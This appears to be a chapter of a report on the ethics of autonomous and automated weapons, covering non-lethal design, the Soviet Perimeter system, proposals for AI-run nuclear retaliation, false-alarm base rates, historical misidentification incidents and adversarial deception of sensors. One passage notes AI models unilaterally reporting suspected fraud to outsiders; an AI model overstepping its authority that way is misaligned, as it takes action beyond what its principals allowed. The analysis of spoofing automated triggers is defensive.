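Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that a robot can wait before shooting. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood accepts this and uses it to argue against their position. He grants that robots may soon aim better than soldiers, process information faster and feel neither fear nor anger. A robot has no life to defend, so when it cannot tell whether a boy is holding a toy gun, it can move closer, while a soldier who did so would risk death.

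Wood then asks why such a machine should ever need to kill. An army wins by causing casualties, and a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. If the robot shoots as well as its defenders claim, it can hit a soldier in the leg and put him out of the war. Killing him would add nothing to the victory, so a robot designed to kill would inflict unnecessary harm. The case against killing is stronger when the enemy is an insurgency, because more of the people the robot shoots will turn out to be civilians, and a state that treats insurgents as criminals owes them a trial. Wood concludes that armies may build autonomous weapons but shouldn't design them to be lethal, and he quotes the engineer John Canning, whose "dream machine" would take a soldier's rifle and saw it in half.

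Wood also makes a legal argument. Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 treats disabling enemy soldiers as sufficient for victory. These rules govern weapons, and Wood insists that a robot is one. A soldier may aim at an enemy's chest, but a weapon that makes death certain when a wound would be as effective is unlawful. One proposal from a project that the ICRC commissioned in the 1990s would have condemned any weapon that killed more than a quarter of its victims in the field, and a robot that aimed at the head and rarely missed would kill a far larger share.

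One legal reply is that combatants may be attacked because of their status. Wood answers that the harm must also be necessary for some military purpose, which is a stricter reading than most armies follow. A commander could also claim some military gain from killing a wounded soldier, who may recover and return to his unit. Wood accepts that a real advantage would defeat his objection, but he says the state that wants the weapon must prove it.

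A moral objection to holding fire is that it can endanger the people the machine is protecting. A robot standing between a gunman and a school has no life of its own to lose, but the children are in more danger the longer it waits. Haque's demand that soldiers accept risk to be surer of their target does not easily extend to schoolchildren, who never agreed to bear that risk. Shooting to wound may not protect them either, since a hostage-taker shot in the knee can still pull the trigger and a wounded man wearing a bomb may still be able to set it off.

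Suppose a shot meant to kill stops 95 per cent of attackers, while a shot meant to disable stops half and kills one in ten of the people it hits. If failing to stop an attacker and killing someone who is not a threat each count as a loss of 10, and injuries and the attacker's life count for nothing, the disabling shot is better until the system is about 67 per cent sure of the threat, and the lethal shot is better above that. With these invented numbers, Wood is right when identification is poor, but his case weakens as the evidence for a threat improves. Giving weight to the attacker's life would raise the threshold.

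Wood proposes that in urgent cases the robot can ask a person for permission to kill. If there will be no time to ask, the person can give blanket permission in advance. If nobody answers, the robot keeps working but uses only force that it doesn't expect to be lethal. Wood concedes that civilians or friendly soldiers might die because of this caution, but claims that on average fewer people would die than with lethal machines. He has no data to support that claim, and nobody else could have much either.

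Wood concedes more than he seems to realise when he allows blanket permission. A person who authorises a machine to kill at its own discretion during the next hour has activated an autonomous weapon, as this report uses the term. The frigate's captain does the same when she puts the gun in automatic mode. Wood's argument therefore allows lethal autonomy in emergencies, provided that a person deliberately turns it on for that emergency. It rules out a sentry gun that has lethal force as its everyday setting.

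### The Dead Hand

Engineers usually want a weapon to do less when it loses contact with its commanders, as Devitt's drone does when it abandons its mission. But in the 1970s, Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, a nuclear command system for which lost contact was part of the trigger. It was meant to ensure that a surprise attack on the leadership in Moscow couldn't prevent retaliation.

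In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (1993) pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would activate it by sending a special radio station a message that included part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the system's instruments then registered both a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the station would compose a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would launch themselves, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and radio the order to fire directly to the nuclear missiles, without involving the missiles' crews.

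The Soviets rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. A radio rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, forty minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

Accounts differ on how much people would decide. Blair described a small team at the radio station that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automatic. *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (ABC News) reported that the system wasn't completely automatic. *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* (IEEE Spectrum) quotes a fuller account from Wired magazine. In that account, if the sensors detected an attack but the line to the general staff still worked, the system shut down after perhaps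 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the line was dead, the system gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. A 2012 essay in West Hawaii Today about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, also says a handful of duty officers would make the decision.

If that version is right, Perimeter was a system that would automatically hand authority to a person, who could contribute doubt. During a Soviet exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens, and then someone asked him to push a button. According to a general's recollections, published by the National Security Archive in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), Brezhnev trembled and asked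 the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A junior officer in a bunker would have had nobody to ask, and only a dead line and sensor readings to go on.

The best argument for Perimeter is that it made waiting safer. A leader who fears that the first missiles will kill him has a reason to launch as soon as he gets a radar warning, even if it may be false. If he knows that retaliation will follow his death, he can wait to see whether anything lands. This would reduce the danger of war by mistake, but the Soviets weakened the deterrent by keeping the system secret. Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity, because a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

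The United States dealt with the same problem by delegating authority to military commanders. Blair reports that, until at least the mid-1980s, they could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wanted both countries to dismantle these arrangements. But the American arrangement shows that a state can plan for the loss of its leaders without leaving the launch to a machine, which counts against the claim that automation is necessary.

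### An American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the time to decide how to answer an attack is disappearing. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Intercontinental missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and Lowther and McGiffin cite an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile. They suggest that the president might decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and leave artificial intelligence to detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it. Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within weeks that the idea should not be pursued.

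The two men returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, on the website War on the Rocks. Under their plan, a newly elected president would work through a set of scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only speed up the warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis and announce to the enemy, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to produce the same result at each step, and a person would have to step in if their results differed. This safeguard is sensible, but when the evidence is hardest to read, it brings back the delay that the system was supposed to remove.

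The alternatives listed in the 2019 article also undermine its claim that automatic retaliation is necessary. The first is a force that can survive a surprise attack, with missiles on trucks and trains, so that the country can absorb the blow before deciding what to do. The article objects that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation wouldn't prevent those deaths either, because the missiles would already be on their way when it responded. It could save people only by destroying weapons the enemy hadn't yet fired or by deterring the attack, and a force that is sure to survive can also deter an attack.

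### Kavka's paradox

Nuclear retaliation differs from every other use of force considered so far because its purpose is deterrence. Unlike the gun on the frigate, which is useful when it fires, a retaliatory system is useful because its existence deters an attack, and it has already failed if it ever has to fire.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a country that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill enormous numbers of innocent people and save hardly anyone. Forming this intention seems right because it will probably prevent a war, yet most of us think it is wrong to intend something we know to be wrong, as retaliating would be. It is also hard to see how a decent leader could sincerely intend to retaliate if she foresees that she will have no good reason to do so once deterrence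 has failed.

A leader who hands retaliation over to a machine makes the same decision to kill, only earlier. She doesn't have to resolve to kill anyone after the attack, because she only switches the system on, and a later change of heart makes no difference. But when she activates it, she knows what it will do if deterrence fails, so her justification has to cover that launch as well as the peace she hopes for.

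An automated nuclear deterrent could prevent enough war to justify its risk. Suppose it reduces the yearly chance of a surprise attack but adds some chance of launching in error, and that either event would start an equally destructive war. It then saves lives only if the reduction is larger than the added risk. If the chance of a surprise attack was one in 10,000 a year without the system, even a perfect deterrent would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average. The history of nuclear false alarms makes such a low error rate hard to believe.

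Automated retaliation should also be compared with the best alternative, which is retaliation that people control. An attacker who thinks a surviving submarine crew is 90 per cent likely to fire back has very little more to gain than one who is certain of it. So the machine adds little deterrence unless the enemy thinks he can kill or cut off nearly everyone who could give the order. It also removes the chance that someone will recognise an error and refuse. Even if the threat to retaliate is justified, automating it fails the test of necessity because retaliation under human control already provides most of the deterrence.

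*Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* finds no legal ground for excluding autonomous weapons from self-defence in advance. It concludes that their legality depends on how people programmed them and whether people activated them in the right circumstances. Any force used in self-defence must still be necessary and proportionate. A pre-selected nuclear strike would have to meet both requirements in a situation that nobody had seen when the strike was selected.

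The United States, Britain and France stated in 2022 that they would keep human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) concludes that nuclear states now share a preference for keeping AI out of launch authority. Russia joined neither commitment, and Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of its missile forces who described Perimeter as improved and working.

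These are political promises that no inspector can verify, and their wording allows a good deal of automation. A system is arguably under human control even if it gathers and assesses the warning data, then presents one recommended response to a frightened officer with four minutes left. Perimeter is too, if the officer in the bunker really has a choice. The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar warn that a "cyber dead hand", which would attack an enemy's power and water supplies if its owner were cut off, could appeal to states that can't afford a nuclear arsenal.

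### When doing nothing is the worse mistake

Holding fire should not be the rule for every machine in every case of doubt, because attackers who get through still kill people. The calculation of the value of waiting set never firing at zero only as a convenient baseline.

Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, gives the example of Rwanda. In about 100 days in 1994, killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people, or 5,000 a day on the lowest estimate, mostly with crude weapons. Bill Clinton later said that intervention might have saved 300,000 of them. Wood blames the lack of political will to intervene on the deaths of American soldiers in Somalia the year before, and argues that a state could have sent autonomous weapons without risking its own troops. Critics worry that states will fight more wars if they can risk fewer soldiers. Wood replies that the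 same objection would apply to body armour and field hospitals, and that some wars should be fought.

He is right that staying out had terrible consequences, but it is less clear that autonomous weapons could have prevented them. The killers and their victims were often neighbours who dressed alike, and no target profile could have reliably distinguished them. Machines might have held a road open, or guarded the doorway of a church where people were hiding and disabled anyone who attacked with a machete. That would fit Wood's own case against lethal design. The example supports intervening, perhaps with robots, much better than it supports letting robots decide whom to kill.

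Inaction is a sensible default when a mistaken action can't be undone, waiting does little harm and someone else can still step in. The case of the man at the fence meets all three conditions. The case of the frigate under attack doesn't, because holding fire whenever there is doubt may mean losing the ship, and nobody else will have time to save it. The default for the frigate's gun has to depend on where the ship is and what the crew have reason to expect.

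AI developers face a less dangerous version of this problem when models doing office work come across what looks like fraud or sabotage. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to prefer cautious steps, such as raising the concern with the people they work for, asking for clarification or declining to continue. For now, it all but rules out reporting to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells its models to stay within the scope that people have agreed. Neither company wrote these rules for weapons, but Anthropic's reasons apply to weapons too. A model often has only part of the relevant information, can't go away and check, may be the target of deliberate provocation, and can repeat the same mistake in every copy.

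Anthropic also accepts that refusing has downsides, and it advises a model to raise doubts before it starts a task, because a job abandoned halfway can do more harm than one finished or never begun. This advice matters even more for a weapon, because a crew that relies on an automatic gun has put away its other defences. If the gun reverts to requiring human approval when a missile is three seconds from impact, the crew would have been safer if they had never switched it on.

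## Can a real attack be told from a false alarm?

The certainty threshold is how probable a threat must be before a weapon may fire. A sensor's accuracy figures aren't enough to calculate that probability, because it also depends on how often attacks happen. Attacks are so rare that a detector can classify almost every case correctly and still raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose that one watch in 10,000 contains a real attack, which is the base rate. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and its false alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, so it reports an attack on one quiet watch in a thousand. Over a million watches there will be 100 attacks, and the sensor will catch 99 of them. There will also be 999,900 quiet watches, and about 1,000 of these will produce a false alarm. The chance that any one alarm is real is

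99 / (99 + 1,000) = 0.09

or 9 per cent. The figure of 99 per cent is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. The officer on duty needs the chance of an attack if there is an alarm.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as probable if there is an attack as if there isn't. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack were only 1 to 9,999, so multiplying by 990 raises them only to about 1 to 10, even though the alarm is strong evidence.

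### When a second sensor helps

The obvious remedy is to wait for a second sensor of the same quality to agree. The benefit depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. The table again covers a million watches with 100 attacks.

| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
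|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, 10% of the first one's false alarms also trip the second | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| The same, but both sensors detect every attack | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors that each detect only 80% of attacks, independent errors | 64 | 1 | 98% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor has a likelihood ratio of 990, like the first. If one false alarm in ten trips both sensors, the second's ratio drops to 0.99/0.1, or 9.9, and an alarm from both narrowly fails even Ferzan's lenient test, which requires that the target is more likely than not to be genuine. Making both sensors perfect at detecting attacks raises the probability that the target is genuine by one percentage point. Agreement between two much poorer sensors with independent errors is far stronger evidence of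 an attack, but they miss 36 attacks in 100, which a frigate's crew could not accept.

Even a small overlap between two sensors' false alarms makes a double alarm much less reliable. If 1 per cent of the first sensor's false alarms also trip the second, a double alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. Reaching 99 per cent requires an overlap of about one in a thousand, and engineers would need to see several thousand false alarms to confirm a figure that small. So they usually have to argue from the design that the sensors are independent, by asking what single cause could set off a false alarm in both. Fog can affect two cameras at once, and two radars may share software, a power supply or a map. A single accident with a warhead could produce both of Perimeter's main triggers, a dead line to the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby.

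This is the reason to require two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects. The American missile warning system uses satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the rocket itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this pairing "a fundamental and critical design feature".

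### A base rate that nobody can measure

The figure of one attack in 10,000 watches was invented, as any figure for a nuclear attack would be. Nobody has launched nuclear missiles at the United States in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If the daily chance of an attack had stayed constant, about 28,000 days without one would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a chance above roughly one in 9,400, but both one in 10,000 and one in a million would remain possible.

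The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. If that prior chance was one in a million, a single alarm from the same sensor raises it to 0.1 per cent, and two fully independent alarms raise it to only 49 per cent. If it was one in a thousand, a single alarm raises it to 50 per cent. Engineers also can't measure how reliably the sensor detects a kind of attack that has never happened. They can count false alarms on quiet days, but they have to estimate the 99 per cent detection rate from missile tests and simulations.

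The base rate of attacks also changes. A commander in a crisis is right to think an attack more likely than she did last month, but she can't look up how much more likely. Software that leaves out the base rate still depends on an assumption about it, because a rule to fire when a given signal appears makes sense only if attacks are common enough for that signal to be believed.

### Attacks that existed only on screens

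According to Hart and Goldwater, American duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Senior commanders joined four times. There was no attack on any of these occasions. In one of the four cases, a falling rocket body looked like a launch on radar. In another, Soviet troops had fired missiles in training, and the path of one seemed to threaten the United States.

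The other two alarms began inside the warning system. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the system. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the alert ended because the satellites and radars showed no attack.

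The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing simulation software that crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

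Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that a White House aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the incident in November 1979, while *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) links the "3am phone call" to June 1980.

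To keep its lines to the other command posts open, NORAD constantly sent them a message formatted like an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth about 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:25 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews were running to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

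The officers soon concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a software change made after the first alarm had not caught the second immediately.

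Senators Hart and Goldwater conclude that the machines failed and the people corrected them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* is more critical of the officers, who gave great weight to a screen of random numbers and kept following their checklists even though they could see the direct data from satellites and radars. The duty officer at the Pentagon called in senior commanders about ten minutes after everyone had apparently decided that the warning was false. The senators say he did so to close the incident, an explanation the later paper calls "way too generous".

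An automatic rule could have done better or worse than these people, depending on where it took its data. A rule that required direct reports from a satellite and a radar would have dismissed the November and June alarms within seconds. One that relied on the command post displays would have acted on an imaginary attack, even if it had required two displays to agree, because NORAD supplied both. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command was already applying a rule of this second kind, since he had orders to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. After June, new orders required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first.

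A 9 per cent chance of attack may well justify starting bombers' engines, because crews can shut them down again and bombers caught on the ground are lost. The same chance would not justify firing a missile. Starting the engines still carried a risk, because Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own. When journalists asked about this, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

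NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test centre and stopped using the attack format for its line checks. GAO, Congress's auditor, expected these changes to prevent a repeat of both faults, but warned in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that no system can cover every exception. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new, and he had no radar evidence because it was too early for radar to detect a missile. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

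Petrov's best-known reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, although *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* cautions that the story is "a bit more complicated". His reason can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of false alarms show so few. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 50, reducing a 9 per cent chance to 0.2 per cent. A program could apply the same rule if someone had thought to write it. A program that waited for radar would also have held fire, but one that launched on the satellite warning alone would have started a war.

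The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 is a harder case because the sensors worked correctly. Scientists had launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews saw a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. The alert went to Boris Yeltsin, who later said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers tracking the rocket could see that it was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

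A second kind of sensor would not have corrected this mistake, because a satellite would have correctly detected a real rocket motor too. Pairing satellites with radars protects against clouds and faulty chips, but much less against a harmless object that looks like a weapon. To tell the two apart, the system needs different information, such as a launch notice or a few more minutes of trajectory. A system that automatically counted one object as an attack would have fired, while one that waited to see where the object was going would have done as well as the Russians did.

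### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that 290 people died.

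The cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 had working sensors, but its crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that climbed throughout, sent a civilian transponder code, and was near 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles.

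The mistake about the aircraft's identity probably began when one operator aimed his identification equipment at the airliner as it took off, then went almost 90 seconds without adjusting the range setting to follow it. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably answered, and he reported its reply as the airliner's.

The report of a descent is harder to explain. The inquiry found that the console of the man who kept announcing it showed the aircraft climbing. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress distorts the data to fit what he already expects. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The captain asked about the aircraft by its old track number, which the computer had since given to a distant American jet that really was descending. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support, since an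 operator briefly called up the old number and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. If the Navy's historians are right, both the crew's stress and the computer's reuse of a track number contributed to the deaths.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the Department of Defense could not establish that they had reached it independently. They were working on connected voice circuits, and several had already heard the word "F-14". If all four were repeating one error, their agreement didn't confirm the report, just as matching readings from two sensors with the same fault don't confirm each other. The officer who passed the report to the captain could have checked it by glancing at his own screen. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, the captain judged from the aircraft's height and course that it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage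 Command, he thought it was an airliner but assumed that the Vincennes had better information and didn't say so.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Whether an autonomous weapon would have fired on the airliner depends on its target profile. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. It was heading straight for the ship from a military airfield, and it did not answer repeated warnings. A weapon programmed to fire on those facts would have killed the same 290 people even with accurate data, but one that also required a descent or a military code would not have fired.

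Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, doubted that the correct altitude would have shown whether the aircraft was a threat, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He thought the captain's decision was reasonable given that he had under four minutes to make it after first hearing of a possible threat. But over 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, and the inquiry thought that the airliner's pilot was busy and probably not listening to the emergency frequency on which the ship was calling him. His silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and so was the aircraft's course, which the regular route from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would explain.

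### Patriot in 2003 and Flight 752

The base rate can be counted from Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries also fired on friendly aircraft twice, after the system classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, they shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three airmen.

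Two of the 11 targets in those figures, or 18 per cent, were friendly, even though two shootings in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of only about one in 20,000. When friends outnumber enemies by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong targets.

Patriot crews had screens that showed the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review described, and a radio system that asked aircraft to identify themselves in code. US Central Command blamed the loss of the British Tornado on the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted. But the Defense Science Board says the identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If 5 per cent of friendly aircraft failed to answer and enemy missiles never answered, silence would multiply the odds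 that a target was an enemy missile by 20. Starting from nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, the chance that a silent target was a missile would be 0.4 per cent.

So the sensors misclassified the aircraft, and the people failed to notice. According to the Board, the system operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, and its operators had been trained to trust the software. Their officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An operator who accepts whatever icon appears adds no independent evidence. The Board recommended giving operators more control and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. A firing rule could protect returning aircraft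 without any human judgment, as long as the pilots stayed inside the corridors.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with two missiles, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so every bearing was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator couldn't reach his commanders and fired without permission.

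Checking again with the same radar would have repeated the error, but a call to the airport could have exposed it. An automatic weapon using the same bearings would have made the same mistake about the direction. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed a bad rule, but in this case the rule was good and a person broke it. An interlock that blocked firing until headquarters answered would have enforced that rule and saved everyone on board.

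### The alarms that ended well

The nuclear record is too small to justify the confidence often placed in human judgment. People often cite Petrov as proof that a human must stay in the loop, and in 1980 Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. This section has described five nuclear alarms that people judged correctly, two of them produced by one chip in one week. If people misjudged one alarm in five, they would still get five in a row right about a third of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, five successes rule out only a failure rate above 45 per cent.

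The historical record also has survivorship bias. If someone had badly misjudged one of these alarms, there might be no archive and few historians left to record it, so survivors would find no such failures even if they had just been lucky.

According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists also says that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979. The four shootings fit this pattern, since each crew was in a war or expected an attack within hours. The autumn of 1983 is an exception, because Petrov doubted his screen even though relations were very bad after Soviet fighters had destroyed a Korean airliner that September.

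The shootings are also a selected sample, because inquiries examine the airliners that crews destroyed, while hardly anyone records the hundreds that crews looked at and left alone. We therefore can't calculate how often people fail by comparing the near misses with the disasters. The comparison does show that when people succeeded, they usually relied on a second source of information and enough time to consult it, both of which a machine can have.

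### Whether a classifier knows that it is unsure

A modern classifier, which learns to label targets from examples, gives each label a score that looks like a probability. The classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that labels scored 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten. Many neural networks are overconfident. Engineers can often correct this by rescaling the scores against labelled examples, but the correction is reliable only for inputs that resemble those examples.

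Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on how common attackers were in the data the classifier learned from. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of attackers and bystanders, and gives a person a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that the person is an attacker. On a street where one person in 1,000 is an attacker, the same evidence gives odds of only 99 to 999, a probability of about 9 per cent. Unless the designers correct for this, a weapon with a threshold of 0.91 would shoot people with this score, and about ten in eleven of them would be bystanders.

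Unfamiliar inputs cause a deeper problem. A classifier trained to recognise only tanks and lorries has to divide its score between them, even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. Designers have tried to catch such cases by treating low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), argue that this confuses uncertainty about the label with unfamiliarity. A network can have low confidence when classifying a blurred picture of a familiar object and high confidence when classifying a very strange one. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two. They find that larger models, more data and training on unusual examples don't remove the difficulty.

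Adding more classifiers may not help much either, because networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. The differently designed algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's plan for automatic retaliation would share this weakness if they all used the same warning data. Limiting where the weapon can operate and requiring confirmation from a sensor that measures something else is more promising.

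Tests can also reward overconfidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that chatbots guess partly because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. A weapons trial that counts only correct hits likewise favours a weapon that fires at low confidence. Such trials could use the same scoring. With a threshold of 10/11 (about 0.91), a wrong shot would lose ten points and a correct one would earn one.

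## Can sensors and triggers be protected against deception?

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused American warning screens to show incoming missiles. It produced numbers that no real attack would produce, which helped officers recognise the warning as false. An opponent trying to fake an attack would have made the numbers consistent and chosen a week when the officers were expecting one. Accidents happen at some rate regardless of intent, but an adversary searches for inputs that cause errors and uses them when they will do the most damage.

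Testing can't measure the risk of deception the way it measures the risk of accidents. Engineers can count false alarms over thousands of quiet days, but ten years without a successful deception show only that nobody has tried or managed to fool the sensor yet. It may fail every time once somebody learns how.

The two-sensor example shows how much this can matter. Two sensors with independent errors reported 98 of 100 real attacks and raised one false alarm in a million watches, so an alarm from both was 99 per cent likely to be real. Now suppose that on one quiet watch in a thousand somebody deceives both sensors together. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to

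98 / (98 + 1 + 1,000) = 0.09

or 9 per cent, which is what a single sensor achieved without an opponent.

| How often someone deceives both sensors | False alarms from both in a million watches | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 99% |
| Once in 1,000,000 quiet watches | 2 | 98% |
| Once in 100,000 | 11 | 90% |
| Once in 10,000 | 101 | 49% |
| Once in 1,000 | 1,001 | 9% |

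More sensors don't help if the same deception fools all of them. The odds that an alarm is real can't be better than the ratio of real attacks to successful deceptions, no matter how many sensors agree. To meet a certainty threshold of 10/11, real attacks would have to outnumber successful deceptions by at least ten to one. A frigate that comes under attack every night may meet that standard, but nobody could show that a nuclear warning system does, because there are no past attacks to count.

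The owner's choices also affect how often others try to deceive the weapon. An automatic response makes forgery more attractive, because the forger doesn't have to convince a person. Keeping the firing rule secret would make forgery harder but would also weaken deterrence. If a president announced that automatic retaliation was on, as Lowther and McGiffin propose, a third country would learn that it could start a war by forging the right signals.

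### Hiding, provoking and framing

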